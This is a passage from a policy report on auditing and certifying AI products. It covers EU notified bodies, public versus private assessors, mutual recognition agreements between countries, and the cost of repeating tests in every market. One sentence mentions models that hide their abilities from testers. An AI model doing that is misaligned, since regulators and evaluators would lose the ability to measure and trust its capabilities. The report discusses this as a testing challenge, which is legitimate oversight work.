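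Many notified bodies for medical devices didn't reapply under the EU's new rules or waited years for approval. There were about 80 of these bodies in 2012, but only about 20 had a designation under the new rules when those rules took effect. By October 2022, designated bodies had received 8,120 applications from manufacturers and issued 1,990 certificates. Hospitals risked losing devices that worked well, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. As a result, many devices stayed on sale for years longer with certificates from the old, weaker system. Legislators might have avoided much of the queue by introducing the new rules in stages, starting with implants.

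The AI Act applies some of what Europe learned from PIP, such as giving notified bodies access to a company's premises and the power to run tests. But its procedure for biometric software requires only "periodic audits", which needn't be unannounced. If a company showed its notified body a special version of the software, much as PIP did with its gel, the notified body could detect this by buying the product as an ordinary customer and comparing the two versions' answers. Safeguards are stronger for AI in medical devices, because the stricter medical rules still apply to it.

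### Who assesses the most dangerous technologies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected PIP's factory in 2000, when PIP wanted to sell salt-water implants in America. It found at least eleven departures from good manufacturing practice and sent the company a warning letter. These were serious faults, but TÜV Rheinland continued to certify the factory for years. The FDA didn't discover the industrial silicone, and a single inspection doesn't prove that public inspectors are better.

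Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, asked more generally when governments do this work themselves. They compared nine systems of auditing, eight of them American:

- approval of civil aircraft, radio devices and medical software
- cybersecurity checks at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors
- audits of company accounts and monitoring of financial securities
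- the EU's audits of large online platforms

For each system, they estimated how uncertain the risks were, how badly outsiders could suffer, how sensitive the information was, and how hard it was to check a company's claims. They used rough measures, such as the government's secrecy classification for sensitivity and the share of international standards still under development for uncertainty. They then ranked the systems by how much of the work public bodies did, from writing the tests to judging the results.

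Public bodies did more where these four factors were high and a few companies dominated the industry. In aviation, officials take part at every stage. For radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and officials mainly supervise the firms. There are too many kinds of radio device for officials to test each one, and a faulty one seldom does much harm.

On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that governments participate directly in the most sensitive tests of advanced AI, such as those that examine a model's internals or check whether it can help with biological weapons. Under public supervision, private firms could audit companies' governance and most of their security, and run simpler tests. The study does not cover finished products such as the hiring agent.

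Stein and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in their comparison, which recorded who does the auditing but didn't measure whether it works. They assume that a system works well when its auditors suit its risks, so their recommendation depends partly on existing industries having got this roughly right. They also found no major differences between the American systems and their European and British counterparts. Medical devices look like an exception, since the FDA approves the riskier ones in America and private notified bodies approve them in Europe.

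There are reasons to favor public assessors beyond the nine cases. A government inspector has no client to lose and can handle secrets that a private firm perhaps shouldn't hold. Frontier AI also has few developers, so the number of audits might be manageable. These advantages matter most for risks like biological weapons, where a lenient private auditor could do the most harm and a public report could help an attacker.

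The main difficulty is finding enough qualified staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU could need hundreds of staff, with up to a dozen auditors gathering evidence on a single threat. They call this a rough first estimate and base it on an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, so the number would probably be higher now. Many of the staff would have to be technical specialists, as more than 70% of the FDA's auditing teams are, and AI companies would compete to hire them. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited more than a hundred technical staff, which suggests that a government can hire such specialists if it makes the effort.

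A public body without enough staff may hand the work back to industry. America's aviation regulator delegated much of the safety approval of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Failing government inspections also led to Gujarat's private audits. An underfunded public assessor could be worse than a private one if everyone assumes that the government has checked.

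Stein and colleagues suggest funding public assessors with a mix of taxes and industry fees. They would also let governments use approved outside experts when there is a backlog. This seems the most practical approach for frontier models, provided that the government chooses the experts and sets their fees.

Notified bodies have no role in assessing general-purpose models themselves. The Commission's AI Office supervises those models and can evaluate them itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the July amendment, the AI Office must have adequate resources "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the number of evaluators it can hire still depends on the EU's budget negotiations.

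## Recognising certificates across borders

The seller of the hiring agent will probably want customers in more than one country. Suppose it has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a British firm and a bias test from a laboratory in Singapore, and wants to sell in Germany and California. Both places could make it start again or, under a *mutual recognition* agreement, accept some of the work already done. There are three ways to arrange this.

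| Route | Who agrees | What a country has to believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement among accreditors | The bodies that accredit certifiers | Foreign accreditors check certifiers as carefully as its own does |
| Treaty | Governments | Foreign assessors can apply its rules properly |
| Mapping table | Anyone who compares two documents | A requirement in one document amounts to the same thing as a requirement in the other |

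### Accepting a measurement or a pass

Suppose the Singapore laboratory tested 10,000 pairs of applications and found that older applicants got interviews four percentage points less often than younger ones. Suppose also that Singapore tolerated a gap of five points and California only three. California could accept the measurement and still reject the agent, because it would only have to believe that the laboratory had counted correctly. If California accepted Singapore's pass, it would also be adopting Singapore's view of how much unfairness is tolerable, and California officials would have to justify that view to the 58-year-old applicant.

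Treaties usually let each country keep its own rules and recognise only the results of tests done abroad. A foreign laboratory tests the product against the rules of the country that will import it. A 2004 agreement between the EU and the United States went further, letting makers of some ship equipment sell in both places after meeting one side's requirements. This was possible because both sides had already based those requirements on the same international shipping conventions.

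AI measurements are less useful outside the country where they were made. A radio transmitter gives off much the same signal in Singapore as in California, but a hiring agent might treat applicants with Malay names fairly and those with typically Black American names unfairly. Before relying on a Singaporean laboratory's figures, California would need to know which fictional applicants the laboratory had used in its tests.

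### The EU–US agreement of 1998

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition Between the European Community and the United States* (1998) has six annexes, each for a different sector. Once a joint committee had listed them, American assessors could check American products against European rules, and European assessors could do the reverse. The preamble required recognition to give each side as much assurance as its own procedures did.

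| Sector | What each side would accept | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telecoms equipment and electromagnetic interference | Work by the other side's listed assessors | In operation since about the start of 2001 |
| Recreational boats | Work by the other side's listed assessors | Came into operation |
| Electrical safety | Work by the other side's listed assessors | The EU suspended it in 2003 |
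| Medical devices | Inspection reports and some product evaluations | Never fully came into operation |
| Medicine plants | Inspection reports | Stalled, then came into operation in 2017 |

Telecoms was the easy case for mutual recognition because engineers can measure whether a device interferes with others, mistakes seldom hurt anyone, and the American communications regulator was already moving routine approvals to private firms. Even so, the first two decisions in the US trade representative's list, *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions*, amended the annexes and their transition periods, and only the third dealt with listing assessors.

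The United States and the EU failed to make mutual recognition of electrical safety certificates work because they disagreed over who should judge the laboratories. The American workplace safety agency held that it had to judge each European laboratory itself, while the EU expected it to rely on the European authorities that had already vetted them. American manufacturers also had little to gain, since European law already let them declare the electrical safety of most products themselves.

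The two health annexes required more of regulators. The medicines annex covered reports on whether plants follow good manufacturing practice, and the devices annex added some product evaluations (Federal Register, 1998). The FDA had three years to decide whether the medicine inspectorates of 15 European countries were equivalent to its own. It didn't finish, and in 2004 ten more countries joined the EU.

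By the time the two sides tried again, a lot of drug production had moved to India and China, so the FDA had its own reason to stop sending inspectors to well-run plants in Europe. A 2012 law also let it rely on any foreign inspectorate it judged capable, even if the procedures differed from its own. From 2014, FDA staff watched European countries audit one another's inspectorates. The FDA recognised the first eight in November 2017 and the last of the 28 in July 2019, more than twenty years after the original agreement took effect. Each side can still inspect any plant itself and still decides separately which medicines to approve.

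The EU's agreement with Canada suggests that the delay wasn't inevitable. That agreement, set out in European Community and Canada (1998), included phases for building confidence and a two-way alert programme, and its medicine inspections were in operation by 2003. In the American case, trade officials had made a promise that a safety regulator had to keep, and the regulator would have taken the blame for a contaminated drug. An AI treaty could easily face similar delays if diplomats sign it before the people who test models want it.

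### How accredited certificates gain acceptance abroad

The British certificate doesn't need a treaty to be recognised abroad, because accreditors have their own agreement. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) used to run one arrangement for certification, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran another for laboratories and inspection. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), a non-profit registered in New Zealand, replaced both organisations. According to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*, it brings together accreditors and other interested parties from 142 countries, and one arrangement replaces the previous two.

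Under this arrangement, accreditors recognise one another's programmes and competence as equivalent (Global ACI, 2026). The Asia-Pacific group, APAC, requires each member to treat another member's accreditation of a certifier as equal to its own, accept the certifier's results on the same basis, and encourage others in its country to do so. A team from other accreditors re-examines each member at least every four years, and a suspended member loses recognition. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026) confirms that regional groups will continue to support these peer evaluations after the merger.

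The accreditors' arrangement does not in itself bind governments. DAkkS (2026), the German accreditor, points out that recognition follows only where a country's law or a contract refers to the arrangement. By spring 2026, DAkkS had not joined Global ACI itself. It had declared its intention to join but was waiting for changes to the organisation's statutes, and Germany's economics ministry would make the final decision.

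The global arrangement also works standard by standard. IAF's (2025) list of members distinguishes two kinds of recognition. Certificates are "equally reliable" if the certifiers follow the same general rules, and "equivalent" if the certified companies also meet the same standard. Members have to add a standard to the arrangement by name before its certificates can count as "equivalent".

The international recognition arrangement does not appear to cover ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. IAF's *GA Resolutions* for 2025 record additions for anti-bribery systems, compliance systems and sustainable seafood, but none for AI. *International Recognition*, from the American accreditor ANAB, omits ISO/IEC 42001 from its list of internationally recognised standards. In *The new Global ACI Accreditation is not available for all ISO Standards*, the training company deGRANDSON counted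 nine management-system standards in the arrangement in April 2026, none of them for AI. A training company is a weak source, but its count fits the official documents. The seller could therefore claim at most that its certificate is "equally reliable" worldwide, and deGRANDSON argues that certificates for unlisted standards have no international recognition at all.

The Asia-Pacific group has moved faster and now lists AI management systems in its own agreement. APAC (2025) had already endorsed ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for AI certifiers, in a September 2025 document. Months before ISO published those rules, SAC's *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* announced that Singapore's accreditor would assess certifiers against the final draft. A certificate accredited in Singapore may therefore be easier to use in another Asian country than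 in Germany.

The global gap might close soon. IAF (2025) reported that in December 2024 members agreed to add the compliance standard, then three years old, and the anti-bribery standard, then eight. ISO/IEC 42001 is now three years old. Until members add it, a certifier has a practical reason to collect several accreditations, as BSI has done, because a customer may trust only the mark it knows.

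### Tables that match one standard to another

Anyone can make a mapping table, often called a crosswalk, without another body's consent. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001:2023* (2024) compares the AI standard with a private catalogue of controls, using five relationships from a NIST method. One requirement can equal another, contain it, fall inside it, overlap with it, or be unrelated to it.

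Suppose scheme A requires bias tests by age, sex and race, and scheme B requires them only by sex and race. A seller that has passed A has done every test B requires, but a seller that has passed B still has to test for age. If two schemes merely overlap, each requires something the other doesn't, so passing one is never enough for the other. Even if one scheme overlaps with a second, and the second with a third, the first and third may have no requirements in common.

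Singapore has used such tables more than any other government. AI Verify, which it launched in 2022, combines a checklist of processes with free software for testing a model's fairness, robustness and explainability. In October 2023 Singapore and NIST published a mapping between AI Verify and NIST's AI risk framework, and Singapore later added one for ISO/IEC 42001. A company that has completed AI Verify's checks can look up which parts of NIST's framework it has probably covered.

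This saves paperwork, but it doesn't oblige anyone to accept the result. NIST's framework is voluntary and has no official certificate, as CEPA notes, so there is no American certificate for a Singaporean report to replace. AI Verify reports can also be self-declarations, since a company may run the tests itself. Singapore doesn't promise that tested systems are free of bias.

Mapping helps least when two documents have different purposes. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the international standard covers an organisation's practices, while the EU's AI Act covers individual systems. In July 2026 Europe's standards bodies published their first standard for the Act, on quality management. CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards, since they overlap but aren't interchangeable. A mapping could show the seller which documents to reuse,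 but it wouldn't give the seller the European presumption of conformity.

### What governments have built for AI so far

| Arrangement | What it could carry across a border | State |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Verify's mappings | Documents and process checks | In use, without legal effect |
| Joint tests by national AI institutes | Testing methods | In use, mainly as research |
| Asia-Pacific accreditors' agreement | ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | Lists AI; how much companies use it is unclear |
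| Article 39 of the EU's AI Act | Assessments by foreign bodies | Apparently only on paper |
| Reuse clause in California's SB 813 | Earlier audits and reports | Only on paper |

Article 39 lets an assessor from outside the EU do a notified body's work if its country has an agreement with the EU and the assessor meets the Act's requirements or equivalent ones. The EU already has recognition agreements with countries such as Canada, Japan and Australia, but they cover listed sectors and predate the Act. Until the EU makes an agreement that covers AI, a foreign testing firm has to set up a European company and apply for notified body status through it. British testing firms lost that status after Brexit, and BSI kept certifying medical devices through a Dutch subsidiary.

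National AI institutes have done more practical work. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. A second exercise, in 2025, tested two models in ten languages and found safeguards somewhat weaker outside English. A third tested agents, including whether they leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The institutes didn't certify anything, but regulators would have to do this kind of work before trusting one another's results. A government that accepted foreign results in 2023 couldn't have known how much a score depended on the testing laboratory rather than the model.

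In the final text that GovBuddy reproduces, California's clause requires the state agency to limit duplicate work "to the extent practicable" by accepting audits and reports that companies prepared for substantially similar requirements, provided they also satisfy California's. The text doesn't exclude foreign reports. But the clause is in the section on how an IVO gets its designation, so it may help certifiers more than developers. A certifier that an accreditor has already examined might submit the accreditor's report instead of undergoing a new review. The agency can't accept reports this way until it writes its rules.

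### One lax country and twenty markets

The main danger of recognising certificates early is that the least careful assessor decides for everyone. Suppose twenty countries check AI products separately, and nineteen would mistakenly pass a certain unsafe agent 5% of the time, while the other would pass it half the time. A seller that applied in all twenty would get into about one and a half markets on average (19 × 0.05 + 0.5 = 1.45).

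If all twenty countries recognised one another's certificates, the seller could apply only in the lax one and would have a 50% chance of entering all twenty. If it could try the others after a refusal, and their mistakes were independent, its chance would rise to about 81% (1 − 0.5 × 0.95¹⁹). The reporters with the invented hip implant found a similar weakness among Europe's notified bodies.

Peer review is supposed to identify countries with lax accreditation, and it probably catches obvious incompetence. But accreditors may be lenient with peers who will later review them. Under IAF's rules, only signatories to the arrangement could vote on decisions about other signatories, so the people who used the certificates had no vote on whether to remove one.

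Early recognition can also discourage countries from developing better tests. A country that invented a way to catch models that hide their abilities would gain little from it if developers could use a certificate from a country that didn't use the method.

### The price of testing everything again

Refusing to recognise other countries' certificates also has costs, which are harder for small companies to bear. If an assessment costs $40,000 and ten countries each require their own, the seller pays $400,000. That is 20% of a year's revenue for a start-up earning $2 million, but 0.02% for a company earning $2 billion. CEPA worries about small vendors even with two overlapping standards. Separate assessments in every country could protect the largest developers from competition without making any product safer.

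For frontier models, the shortage of evaluators matters more than the fees. If ten countries each wanted six developers assessed, and each assessment took as long as METR's work inside Anthropic (about 140 working days), the total would be 8,400 working days, or about 38 years of one person's time. Most of that work would repeat what other evaluators had already done.

A second laboratory can catch the first one's mistakes, but the tenth repeat of the same test adds much less than the second. Ten countries would do better to share the results of two good tests and spend the money saved on testing things nobody has looked at, such as how the agent behaves in each country's main language.

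### What past agreements suggest

A sensible agreement would start with results from tests that both sides have run on the same systems. The hiring agent is a good candidate, because regulators could send one frozen version to laboratories in each country, compare the measured gaps, and recognise only the laboratories whose figures agreed within the expected margin of error. The agreement could cover tests for deception only once both sides trusted a way to measure it.

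Regulators would also need to see foreign assessors at work. The FDA made more progress by observing European audits than it had in the three years that the original agreement set aside for judging equivalence. For AI, each side could test the other's assessors on systems with planted faults. Regulators would learn more from this than from reading the assessors' procedures.

A recognition agreement should list each assessor by name, so that regulators can remove a careless one without ending the agreement. The sector annexes of the *Agreement on mutual recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1999) provide for suspending, withdrawing and monitoring individual assessors. An AI agreement should add a shared record of refusals, like the one notified bodies will keep under the AI Act, and rapid alerts when a certified model fails. Alerts matter more for AI than for most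 products because a developer can change a model everywhere at once.

The right to suspend needs limits, because governments can use it for reasons unrelated to safety. In May 2021 the EU stopped recognising Swiss assessments of medical devices under its new rules after talks on a wider political agreement with Switzerland collapsed. Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives inside the EU and relabel their products, although nobody had found that their devices had become less safe. An AI agreement could require a government to give its evidence before suspending an assessor, except in emergencies. It could also let existing certificates remain valid for a few months while another assessor checked them.
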